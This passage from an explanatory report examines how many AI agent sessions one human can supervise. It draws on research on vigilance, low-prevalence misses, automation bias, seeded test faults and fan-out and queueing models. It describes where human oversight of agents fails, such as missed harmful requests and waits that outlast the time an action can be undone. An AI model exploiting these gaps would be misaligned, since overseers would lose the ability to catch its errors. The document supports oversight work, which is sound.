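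Older people can improve as well. In a second experiment, Legault and colleagues trained 20 younger and 20 older adults on the three-ball task for half an hour a week. After five weeks, the older group matched the younger group's starting speed. The younger group had improved by a similar amount, so the gap remained. In *Exploring Deliberate Practice to Reduce Age-Related Performance Differences in a Complex Task*, Prevratil, Charness and Boot (2024) found a large gap of 1.45 standard deviations when people with average ages of 19 and 71 learned a difficult video game. Part of the gap seemed to come from mistakes in strategy that a coach could correct, such as holding the controls down for too long.

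These results come from tasks using dots, balls and games, and none of them shows that a good tracker or a keen gamer catches more faults when supervising several vehicles or AI agents.

### How often age alone would be wrong

Imagine an organisation that wants supervisors who can track at least 3.5 targets, and that judges them by age alone. It accepts every younger applicant and rejects every older one. Assume that there are equal numbers of each, that the younger group averages four targets and the older group three, and that capacity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one target in both groups. The share of younger people who fall below the requirement is then

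Φ((3.5 − 4) ÷ 1) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31 percent,

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. By symmetry, 31 percent of the older group can do the job and get rejected. Age alone therefore misclassifies 31 people in every 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. If one older and one younger person were picked at random, the older one would be the better tracker 24 percent of the time.

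The averages come from Trick and colleagues, but the spread is an assumption. A gap of one standard deviation is close to what Heil found between the oldest controllers and the best age group. The gap in Prevratil and colleagues' video game would correspond to a spread of about 0.7 targets.

| Assumed standard deviation in each group | People misclassified by age | Chance that the older person tracks more |
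|---|---|---|
| 0.5 targets | 16% | 8% |
| 0.7 targets | 24% | 16% |
| 1 target | 31% | 24% |
| 1.5 targets | 37% | 32% |

Setting the requirement halfway between the two averages also makes the age rule look better than it is. If the job needed only two targets, 84 percent of the older group could do it, but the organisation would still turn the whole group away.

Most workplaces choose between people closer in age than 19 and 73. If tracking declines linearly with age, as Wiegand and colleagues found, losing one target over those 54 years means losing about 0.37 targets between the ages of 30 and 50. With the same spread of one target and a requirement halfway between the two averages, judging people by age would misclassify 43 percent of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

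Even a mediocre test would do better. The controllers' test in Heil's study had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. If an equally reliable test measured the right skill, and the organisation set the pass mark at the average, it would wrongly pass or fail about 22 percent of people.

The number of sessions a person oversees should therefore depend on their measured performance. The most direct measure is the share of planted errors, or *seeded faults*, that they catch in time while doing their own kind of work. The test needs a fair number of faults, because someone whose true catch rate is 90 percent will often score between 83 and 97 percent on a set of 20. Until they have results, supervisors of any age can start with a few sessions and add more as long as they keep catching enough of the faults.

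## Switching between tasks and watching for rare faults

A supervisor who catches 90 percent of planted faults while checking one session for half an hour may catch fewer over a full day of switching between sessions where faults are rare. Psychologists have mostly studied the effects of task switching and of rare faults separately, using tasks much simpler than checking an agent's work.

### What a switch costs

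In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people pairs of characters such as "G7" and asked them to say either whether the digit was odd or even, or whether the letter was a consonant or a vowel. The task changed on every second trial, so people knew when a switch was coming, but they still responded more slowly just after it. Time to prepare reduced the delay, though much of it remained even when people had 1.2 seconds. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can partly prepare for a switch in advance, but complete it only when they see something that belongs to the new task.

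The delay is tiny. *The impact of food stimuli and fasting on cognitive control* reports a similar experiment, in which people took an average of 606 milliseconds to classify a digit after classifying another, and 773 milliseconds after switching from a different task. At that rate, a supervisor who switched 200 times a day would lose about half a minute. Errors may matter more, since people usually make more of them immediately after a switch, according to Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003).

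A supervisor who returns to a session must also recall much more than a rule about digits, including the agent's goal and the instructions they gave it. Part of their attention may still be on the session they just left.

### Attention residue

Sophie Leroy, a management researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, calls this second problem *attention residue*, meaning that people keep thinking about one task after moving on to another. *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes her two original experiments. In the first, 84 students worked on a word task and then assessed job applicants' CVs. Some got a version of the word task that was impossible to finish, and half were under time pressure. Between the two tasks, they decided whether strings of letters were real words. Leroy took especially quick recognition of words from the first task as a sign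 that the task was still on their minds.

Students who had finished the word task under time pressure showed the least residue. In the second experiment, with 78 students, those who had finished under time pressure also did better on the CVs. Finishing without time pressure did not help in the same way. Leroy argues that beating a deadline makes people more confident that a task is over.

People who supervise several agents rarely get this sense of completion, because the point of running sessions in parallel is to leave one while its agent is still working. UW News' *Task interrupted* (2018) describes a partial remedy that Leroy and her colleague Theresa Glomb tested. Before turning to the interruption, people took about a minute to write down where they had stopped and what they had left to do. In two experiments with 66 and 44 students, those who wrote this plan remembered more of the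 CVs they read next and made better decisions about them. Leroy and Glomb did not test whether the plan also helped people return to the first task, although Leroy expects it would. A supervisor who switched 40 times a day and wrote a plan each time would spend about 40 minutes a day on them.

### Getting back into a program

Programmers often take many minutes to start writing code again after a break. *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2011) analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions by 86 developers, separated by breaks of at least 15 minutes. None of the sessions involved AI agents. The developers made an edit within the first minute in only 10 percent of sessions, and they started editing without first looking at other parts of the program in only 7 percent.

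In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 85 developers, Parnin and Rugaber found that developers took more than half an hour to make their first edit in about 30 percent of sessions. In the data from one company, developers who first went back to the last code they had edited made a change within a minute 35 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those who looked elsewhere first.

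Interruptions do not account for all of this time. Parnin and Rugaber did not know why people had stopped working, so some of the breaks may have been for lunch or because a task was finished. The developers also spent some of the time before the first edit on reading and debugging that they would have had to do anyway.

In *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, the blogger alexriosme nevertheless uses this research to argue against running five agents at once. If each agent finishes a task every 20 minutes, one of them finishes every four minutes on average. A supervisor who needs 10 to 15 minutes to get back into a task would never get fully into any of them. The argument is plausible for long code reviews, but a supervisor can answer a simple question without reconstructing the program in their head. They can also choose when to switch. alexriosme cites a 2006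 experiment by Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan in which people made twice as many errors when interrupted in the middle of a task as when interrupted between tasks. A supervisor can leave finished work until they are between tasks, but they need to respond immediately if an agent is about to do damage.

### The vigilance decrement

A supervisor who never switched between tasks would still miss some rare faults. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators failed to notice signs of submarines on long watches. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial one small step every second. About a dozen times each half hour, it jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. The watch lasted two hours. People missed roughly 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter in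 every half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in how well people detect rare signals over time the *vigilance decrement*.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed the later research and argued that watching is tiring because it demands constant attention, not because it is boring. People rate these monotonous tasks as hard work and feel more stressed after doing them. Other researchers still think that mind-wandering explains much of the decline in detection. Watchers also become more reluctant to report a signal as they learn how rare signals are, so some missed signals reflect caution rather than an inability to see them. Their ability to tell signals from other events tends to suffer most when events come quickly and they have to compare each one with something they remember. Reading an agent's log as it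 appears, while remembering what the agent was supposed to do, fits that description well.

The clock test models continuous watching, since a double jump is gone as soon as it happens. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* discusses how this differs from reading an X-ray, which a radiologist can study for as long as they like. A supervisor can do the same with an approval request or finished work, but people also miss rare things that stay in front of them.

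### The low-prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task similar to airport baggage screening. People searched cluttered images for a target, taking as long as they wanted. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. This rise in misses is called the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

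Signal detection theory gives two possible reasons. People might become worse at telling targets from harmless items (a loss of *sensitivity*), or they might demand more evidence before reporting a target (a shift in *criterion*). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity.

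A shift in criterion can do a lot of damage by itself. In the simplest version of the theory,

share of targets caught = Φ(*d*′ ÷ 2 − *c*)

share of harmless items wrongly flagged = Φ(−*d*′ ÷ 2 − *c*),

where *d*′ is sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and Φ again gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. Take someone with a sensitivity of 2.5. With a neutral criterion of 0, they catch 89 percent of targets and wrongly flag 11 percent of harmless items. If they raise their criterion to 1, they wrongly flag only about 1 percent, but they also catch only 60 percent of the targets. They are just as good at telling the two apart as they were before.

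Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, presumably because they learned from this feedback how rare targets were. Supervisors of agents seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the problem for them. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which could mean that some studies with weaker results were never published.

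Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), raised a more basic objection: they suspected that people often saw the target but pressed "absent" out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for tools among other objects, and ten of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one and 31 percent when only 2 percent did. Those with it missed 4 and 10 percent respectively, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in a group of ten. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect mattered much in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and are less likely to press the wrong key by reflex.

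A later study suggests that rarity does matter for experienced radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that the share showing cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were spotted by all six in the laboratory. The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, though if anything they should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

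An undo button should therefore help a supervisor who approves requests by reflex, if the action can be undone. It would help less when the supervisor reads a request carefully but expects it to be harmless.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs that used data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A supervisor who is used to catching careless file deletions may therefore miss the first request that would leak a password.

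### Automation complacency and automation bias

In these search tasks, people had to decide for themselves, but an agent also reports on its own work, typically that it has succeeded. *Automation complacency* means checking a system less because it has usually been right. *Automation bias* means giving a computer's advice too much weight, which leads people to miss a problem because the computer did not point it out, or to do something wrong because the computer recommended it. In the web shop, a developer who stops looking at the discount code because the tests usually catch mistakes is complacent. A developer who notices an odd price but approves the change because the agent reports success shows automation bias.

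*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence for complacency and automation bias and traces both to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other things to do. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Supervising several sessions creates the conditions for complacency because the sessions compete for attention.

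Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both beginners and experts. They concluded that practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Some kinds of training still help. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, trainees who had experienced the system's mistakes checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only been warned that it could make them, although still not completely.

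Experience also seems to give some protection against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 percent correctly, and even the most experienced only about 46 percent.

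### One harmful request in 400

Suppose a supervisor uses action approval for five sessions that each make 40 requests a day, and one request in 400 is harmful. The supervisor sees 200 requests a day and a harmful one every two days on average. Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.75 percent of the time.

The person with a sensitivity of 2.5 could keep a neutral criterion and catch 89 percent of the harmful requests, but they would also refuse about 21 safe requests a day, or 47 for each harmful one they stopped. With the stricter criterion, they would refuse only two or three safe requests a day but miss 40 percent of the harmful ones. The drop in wrongly refused requests helps explain why people drift towards the stricter criterion.

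Signal detection theory also gives the criterion that a perfectly rational supervisor would use. They should refuse a request when

how much likelier the evidence is if the request is harmful > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of refusing a safe request ÷ cost of approving a harmful one),

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 399, so the supervisor should refuse only if what they see is more than 399 times likelier to come from a harmful request than from a safe one. If approving a harmful request costs 399 times as much, the threshold falls to 1. Becoming more reluctant to refuse is therefore sensible for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and dangerous when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

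If the agents improve and only one request in 4,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to 3,999, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad. The supervisor meets a harmful request about once every 20 working days, gets less practice at recognising one, and has more reason to trust the agents. All of this makes each remaining fault harder to catch. The remaining faults may also be subtler if the improvements removed the obvious ones first.

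Better agents can still do less harm overall. Assume that the supervisor misses 30 percent of harmful requests when one in 400 is harmful, as the radiologists did in the hospital, and 73 percent when one in 4,000 is, as the *Airport Scanner* players did with the rarest items. These rates come from searching images, so they only illustrate the argument. Over a year of 250 working days, the results would be:

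| | Current agents | Better agents, same number of requests | Better agents, ten times as many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests per year | 125 | 12.5 | 125 |
| Share missed | 30% | 73% | 73% |
| Harmful requests approved per year | 38 | 9 | 91 |

With the same number of requests, the supervisor catches a much smaller share of the faults, but only 9 get through instead of 38. Any improvement that cuts faults to less than 30 percent of their old number must reduce the number approved, even if the supervisor stops reading and misses every fault.

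This argument assumes that the remaining faults are no more serious than before and that people don't respond to better agents by running more of them. In the last column they do run more, and more than twice as many harmful requests get through even though the agents are ten times as reliable. An organisation that judges its oversight by the share of faults caught would see that share fall in both of the last two columns, so it also needs to estimate how many faults get through in total.

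### Seeded faults

Real faults are too rare to show quickly how well a supervisor is doing. In the original example, the supervisor would see only about 12 harmful requests in 25 working days. Seeded faults can provide more cases for measuring the supervisor's performance.

Airports have used this method for years. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) says that screeners who spot the item learn immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the required standard have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest using their own method in a similar way to audit radiologists. None of the radiologists reported recognising the added scans as tests.

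Seeded faults may also help people catch real ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes in a long series of images, one in ten of which contained a T. When they added 50 extra images with a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. Spreading the extra images throughout the task worked about as well as showing a similar number together in the middle.

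In a second experiment, people looked for both a T and an O. When every extra image contained a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra images, which helps explain this result. A fourth experiment showed that the extra images helped even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common. People who received feedback did better overall.

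There is less evidence from the field. Becker and colleagues cite research that found threat detection rose in airports that adopted Threat Image Projection, compared with those that did not, and that screeners found their work more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how much it helps. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A second reader may therefore be a better choice where an organisation can afford one.

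If the organisation adds four harmful-looking requests to the 200 its supervisor sees each day, the supervisor will face 100 seeded faults in 25 days. Each seeded request must be harmless if approved, for example because it points to a copy of the customer database. If the supervisor catches 90 of the 100, their true catch rate for such faults is probably between about 84 and 96 percent. The supervisor will also see a harmful request, real or seeded, about once in every 45 requests instead of once in every 400, which should make them more alert.

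That extra alertness means the score no longer measures how well the supervisor would do without the seeded faults. Evans and colleagues added their scans slowly for this reason. An organisation that wants to know how its supervisors perform under normal conditions should do the same and accept a longer wait for results. If it wants to keep them alert, it has to keep inserting faults frequently. In either case, the faults need to vary. Planting only dangerous deletions would give little evidence of whether the supervisor can spot a discount that is wrong for returning customers, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't help them spot one either.

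## Calculating how many agents fit into one person's time

Seeded faults can show how well a supervisor copes with a given number of sessions, but an organisation first needs a number to try. Robotics researchers estimate one by measuring how long a robot works usefully by itself and how much of a person's time it needs afterwards, then calculating how many robots one person can serve in turn.

The same arithmetic works for agents. Suppose each of the web shop developer's sessions runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, during which the developer reads the agent's work, decides what it should do next and tells it. These times are invented, but using the same ones throughout makes it easier to see why the models give different answers.

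### Neglect time and interaction time

*Neglect time* is how long a supervisor can leave an agent alone before its work falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the supervisor needs to understand the agent's state, decide and give instructions. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used these two times to calculate how much of a person's attention one robot demands:

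attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time).

Each of the developer's sessions demands 3 minutes in every 15, or a fifth of the developer's attention, so five sessions would use all of it. In general, the number that one person can keep working, or fan-out, is one divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain why the calculation adds one. While one session runs for 12 minutes, the developer has time to spend 3 minutes on each of four others, which makes five sessions in total.

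Five agents is the upper limit. With five, the developer would have no free time, and the agents would have to stop exactly 3 minutes apart. If two stopped at the same time, one would have to wait.

The answer also depends on what level of performance is acceptable. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, and made them neglect each robot by giving them sums or a second robot to handle. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of their capacity, while robots that took instructions for only one junction at a time had almost stopped making progress. Someone who wants better performance has to return sooner. If the web shop's developer wanted no agent to spend more than 6 minutes on a misunderstanding, the neglect time would be 6 minutes and the fan-out would be 3.

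A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the developer's agents took 24 minutes to do what they now do in 12, fan-out would rise from 5 to 9, but the developer would still handle at most 20 pieces of work an hour.

### Activity time and the maze experiments

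Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried to measure neglect time by placing a simulated robot at random in a maze and timing how long it made progress. This method overestimated how long people would leave the robot alone. Users often saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with harder ones.

Olsen and Wood therefore measured *activity time*, the time from one instruction until the robot stops making progress or gets another instruction. Their equation is

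fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

This formula doesn't add one because activity time can already include some of the interaction. A car, for example, keeps moving while someone steers it. If the developer's agents keep working during the 3 minutes of attention, their activity time is 15 minutes and fan-out is again 5. If they stop, their activity time is 12 minutes and fan-out is 4. The developer still has five sessions, but only four are working at any moment while the fifth gets attention.

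Interaction time has four parts in Olsen and Wood's account:

- checking on all the robots and choosing which to help
- remembering what that robot was doing
- working out what it should do next
- giving the instruction

In the web shop, the developer's 3 minutes might consist of 20 seconds to notice and choose a session, 50 to recall its task, 90 to judge the work and 20 to type. Faster typing would then save less than 20 seconds. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the need to recall each robot's situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

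To test the equation, Olsen and Wood asked people to use 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it. Nobody could use all 18 at once, so the average number moving gave an estimate of fan-out. Some paid volunteers in earlier tests had hardly tried, so in the main experiments eight people raced each other for cash prizes. The least capable type of robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and kept trying to get closer to its goal, and the most capable planned a route around obstacles it could sense nearby.

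| Robot | Fan-out, dense maze | Fan-out, easier maze | Effort, large display | Effort, small display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 4.48 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 3.63 |

The obstacle density was 35 percent in the dense maze and 22 percent in the easier one. The same person with the same controls could therefore handle as few as one or two robots or as many as nine, depending on the robot and the maze.

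The effort columns are for the dense maze. Effort is activity time divided by fan-out, which Olsen and Wood used in place of interaction time because they couldn't observe people thinking. If their equation is right, effort should depend on the interface, not the type of robot. On the large display, effort didn't differ reliably between the three types. It rose by 25 to 46 percent on a smaller display, where people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

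The equation worked less well when people could barely manage one robot. On the small display, the simplest robot took noticeably more effort than the other two, although the controls were identical. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast in another test, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 and effort fell from 3.5 to 2.5. They suggest that effort fell because people with fewer active robots spend less time monitoring and switching between them.

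The same relationship would make each interaction longer as a supervisor adds sessions, so a capacity estimate based on interaction time with one session will be too high. If the developer had several sessions and spent an extra 30 seconds remembering during each interaction, simple fan-out would drop from 5 to 4.4.

### Adding wait time

Both equations assume that the supervisor responds as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added *wait time*, which is how long a robot or agent that needs attention goes without it. It may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Their formula is

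fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

If each of the developer's sessions waits an average of 3 minutes, fan-out falls from 5 to 3, since 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

This formula is rather strict as a time budget because it counts some minutes twice. When a session waits while the developer helps another one, those minutes already count as interaction time for the other session. Waiting can still do harm, though, since a drone can fly into danger while nobody attends to it. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

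They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers with some experience as pilots. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but people had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened, and in most versions they also had to arm and fire the weapons. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

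Three people used each of four levels of decision support. At the lowest level, the schedule was a table of text. The second level showed it as a timeline, and the third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired automatically unless the person stopped them within 30 seconds, which is a form of management by exception.

Unnoticed problems caused the longest waits, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. People took about 82 seconds to deal with a drone once they turned to it. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all the delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. With the waits included, predicted capacity in the harder session was 36 to 67 percent lower than simple fan-out, with the smallest drop at the highest level of support. The same reductions would cut the developer's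 five sessions to between 1.7 and 3.2.

The recommendations at the third level seem to have backfired. When people had nothing urgent to do, they fixated on smoothing out busy periods the computer had predicted. They repeatedly asked to reschedule targets, and following a recommendation sometimes created a new conflict. Meanwhile, they lost track of the drones, and several long queues formed late in the session. A supervisor of AI agents could make a similar mistake by rearranging a task board while an agent waits for an answer.

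Each level had only three people, so one unusually good or bad participant could change a result a great deal. Unnoticed waits did not differ reliably across the four levels as a whole, although they did differ between the third and fourth in the harder session. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred that a problem was unnoticed when a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing, which would include anyone who had seen the problem and was silently thinking about it. Everyone supervised four drones, so the lower capacities were calculated rather than observed in people supervising fewer. The evidence is good enough to show that unnoticed problems matter, but the percentages are too uncertain to apply to other work.

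### A queue of agents

The 3-minute wait in the example was a guess. Queueing theory provides a way to calculate how long agents wait when the supervisor is busy, using the *machine-repair queue*, a model originally meant for factories. In this model, one mechanic looks after several machines, and a machine that breaks down stays idle until the mechanic has fixed it. Here the developer is the mechanic, and a session that needs attention is a broken machine.

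The standard version assumes that running times and repair times both follow an exponential distribution. In that distribution, short times are common, very long ones happen occasionally, and how long an agent has already run doesn't help predict when it will stop. The example also assumes that the developer notices every stop immediately and deals with the sessions in order.

If *N* is the number of sessions and *P*(*n*) is the share of time when exactly *n* of them need attention, then

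*P*(*n*) = *P*(*n* − 1) × (*N* − *n* + 1) × (3 ÷ 12).

This means that the number of sessions needing attention must rise from *n* − 1 to *n* as often as it falls back. The term in brackets is the number of sessions still running, any of which could stop next. The fraction is the ratio of the time the developer takes to the time an agent runs.

For four sessions, the state in which none needs attention is assigned a weight of 1. The formula gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.094 for one, two, three and four sessions needing attention. The five weights add up to 3.22, so the developer is free 1 ÷ 3.22 = 31 percent of the time and busy the other 69 percent.

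At 3 minutes per interaction, a person who is busy 69 percent of the time handles 13.8 interactions an hour. With four sessions, each one gets attention every 17.4 minutes on average. It runs for 12 of those minutes, gets attention for 3, and waits for the other 2.4. The same method gives the other rows below.

| Sessions | Supervisor busy | Mean wait | Waits over 10 minutes | Agents working on average |
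|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 5% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 10% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.4 minutes | 18% | 3.5 |

Simple fan-out gives a limit of five sessions, but the queue model has no fixed cut-off. A sixth session still adds the equivalent of a third of a working agent, though it makes every other session wait longer.

How much a wait matters depends on what the agent has already done. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still undo an action without further loss. If the wait is longer, human oversight comes too late. Suppose an agent changes live prices in the web shop and then asks the developer to check them, and the shop can reverse the change harmlessly for ten minutes. With five sessions, the average wait is 3.7 minutes, but one request in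 ten would miss that deadline before the developer looked at it.

The queue stays fairly short because an agent that is waiting doesn't produce anything else to check. With review of results, an agent might start its next task while its finished work waits. Three sessions would then produce 15 reviews an hour and keep the developer busy for 45 minutes, or 75 percent of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for this kind of queue:

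mean wait = (*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)) × ((1 + *c*²) ÷ 2) × mean time per review,

where *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *c* measures how much review times vary. For exponential times *c* is 1, so the mean wait is 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 minutes, compared with 1.4 when agents stop and wait. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the wait would be 4.5 minutes. Four sessions would need the developer for every minute of every hour, and random variation would make the backlog grow without limit. Whether agents stop and wait can therefore matter more than adding or removing one session.

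### The 70 percent rule

*Utilisation* is the share of working time in which the supervisor is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse above 70 percent utilisation. In the example, five sessions would use all of the developer's time according to simple fan-out, so a 70 percent limit would allow 3.5. In the machine-repair queue, four sessions just fit within the limit.

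*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) contains much of the evidence for the rule. A 1978 study of air traffic control, using simulations and a queueing model, found that delays grew quickly as utilisation rose from 65 to 75 percent. In 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported that people redirecting simulated missiles performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and other colleagues saw the effect again in 2010 in people who used planning software to control several drones.

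Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own experiment. They had 28 students set aircraft speeds to prevent collisions, and varied the length of the breaks between periods of work. The chance of a mistake rose linearly with utilisation, from about 28 percent when the students were busy a third of the time to about 36 percent when they were busy nine tenths of the time. Each block of work began with a break, so utilisation also rose with time since the last break, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

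Queueing theory gives a reason to be careful when a reviewer is busy about 70 percent of the time, but 70 percent is not a sharp threshold. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the factor *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) rises smoothly and increasingly steeply, from 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time to 2.3 at 70 percent, 4 at 80 percent and 9 at 90 percent. A team that can tolerate long waits could go beyond 70 percent, while a team whose agents might do damage within minutes should stay well below it.

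Busy people may also take longer to notice problems, which the queue example ignored. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that operators took longer to attend to vehicles when utilisation was high. A simulation that included this relationship predicted people's performance more accurately. The waits in the developer's case would therefore probably be longer with five or six sessions than the table shows.

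A supervisor who is 69 percent busy can't necessarily use the other 31 percent for something else. With four sessions running, the first one to stop does so after an average of 3 minutes, so the developer's free time comes in short pieces. Averages also hide bursts of work. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapts fan-out into a dynamic model that predicts workload while someone is supervising.

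### When agents run for longer

If an agent can run for an hour instead of 12 minutes, it might seem that one person could supervise five times as many. But the agent will usually have done more work, and somebody has to check it. With 60 minutes alone and 15 minutes of review, fan-out is

60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5,

exactly as before. If the review took 10 minutes, fan-out would be 7, and if it took 20, only 4. Longer autonomy increases the number of sessions only if checking time grows more slowly than running time.

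With five sessions in the machine-repair queue, multiplying both times by five also raises the mean wait from 3.7 minutes to almost 19, although the supervisor is still busy 80 percent of the time. An agent that misunderstood the task in its first minute could build on the mistake for more than an hour before anyone looked.

Instructions that let an agent work independently for longer can also take longer to write. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that could work alone for a long time if people described the world and the robot's goals in formal logic. Writing those instructions might take so much effort that the robot would need more attention overall. An afternoon spent specifying a task for an agent therefore counts as interaction time, even though it comes before the run.

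*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) gives a mathematical method for spacing human checks during a piece of work, and its settings favour earlier checks when long drafts are hard to review. In the web shop, the developer might look at the planned discount rules after five minutes instead of waiting an hour to read all the code. If the early check cleared up a misunderstanding, the final review would be shorter, but the developer would have one more interruption.

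Better agents don't always reduce checking by a predictable amount either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many supervisors may therefore have had much shorter neglect times than the agents' longest possible runs suggest.

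Mixing long and short sessions causes another difficulty. Crandall and colleagues consider a team of different robots feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose the developer has one session that runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of review, and another that runs for an hour and then needs 15. Together they take up only two fifths of the developer's time, but the 15-minute review is longer than the short session's 12-minute neglect time. The developer would have to interrupt the review and return to it later, with the usual disruption of switching tasks.

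### Timely attention and correct judgement

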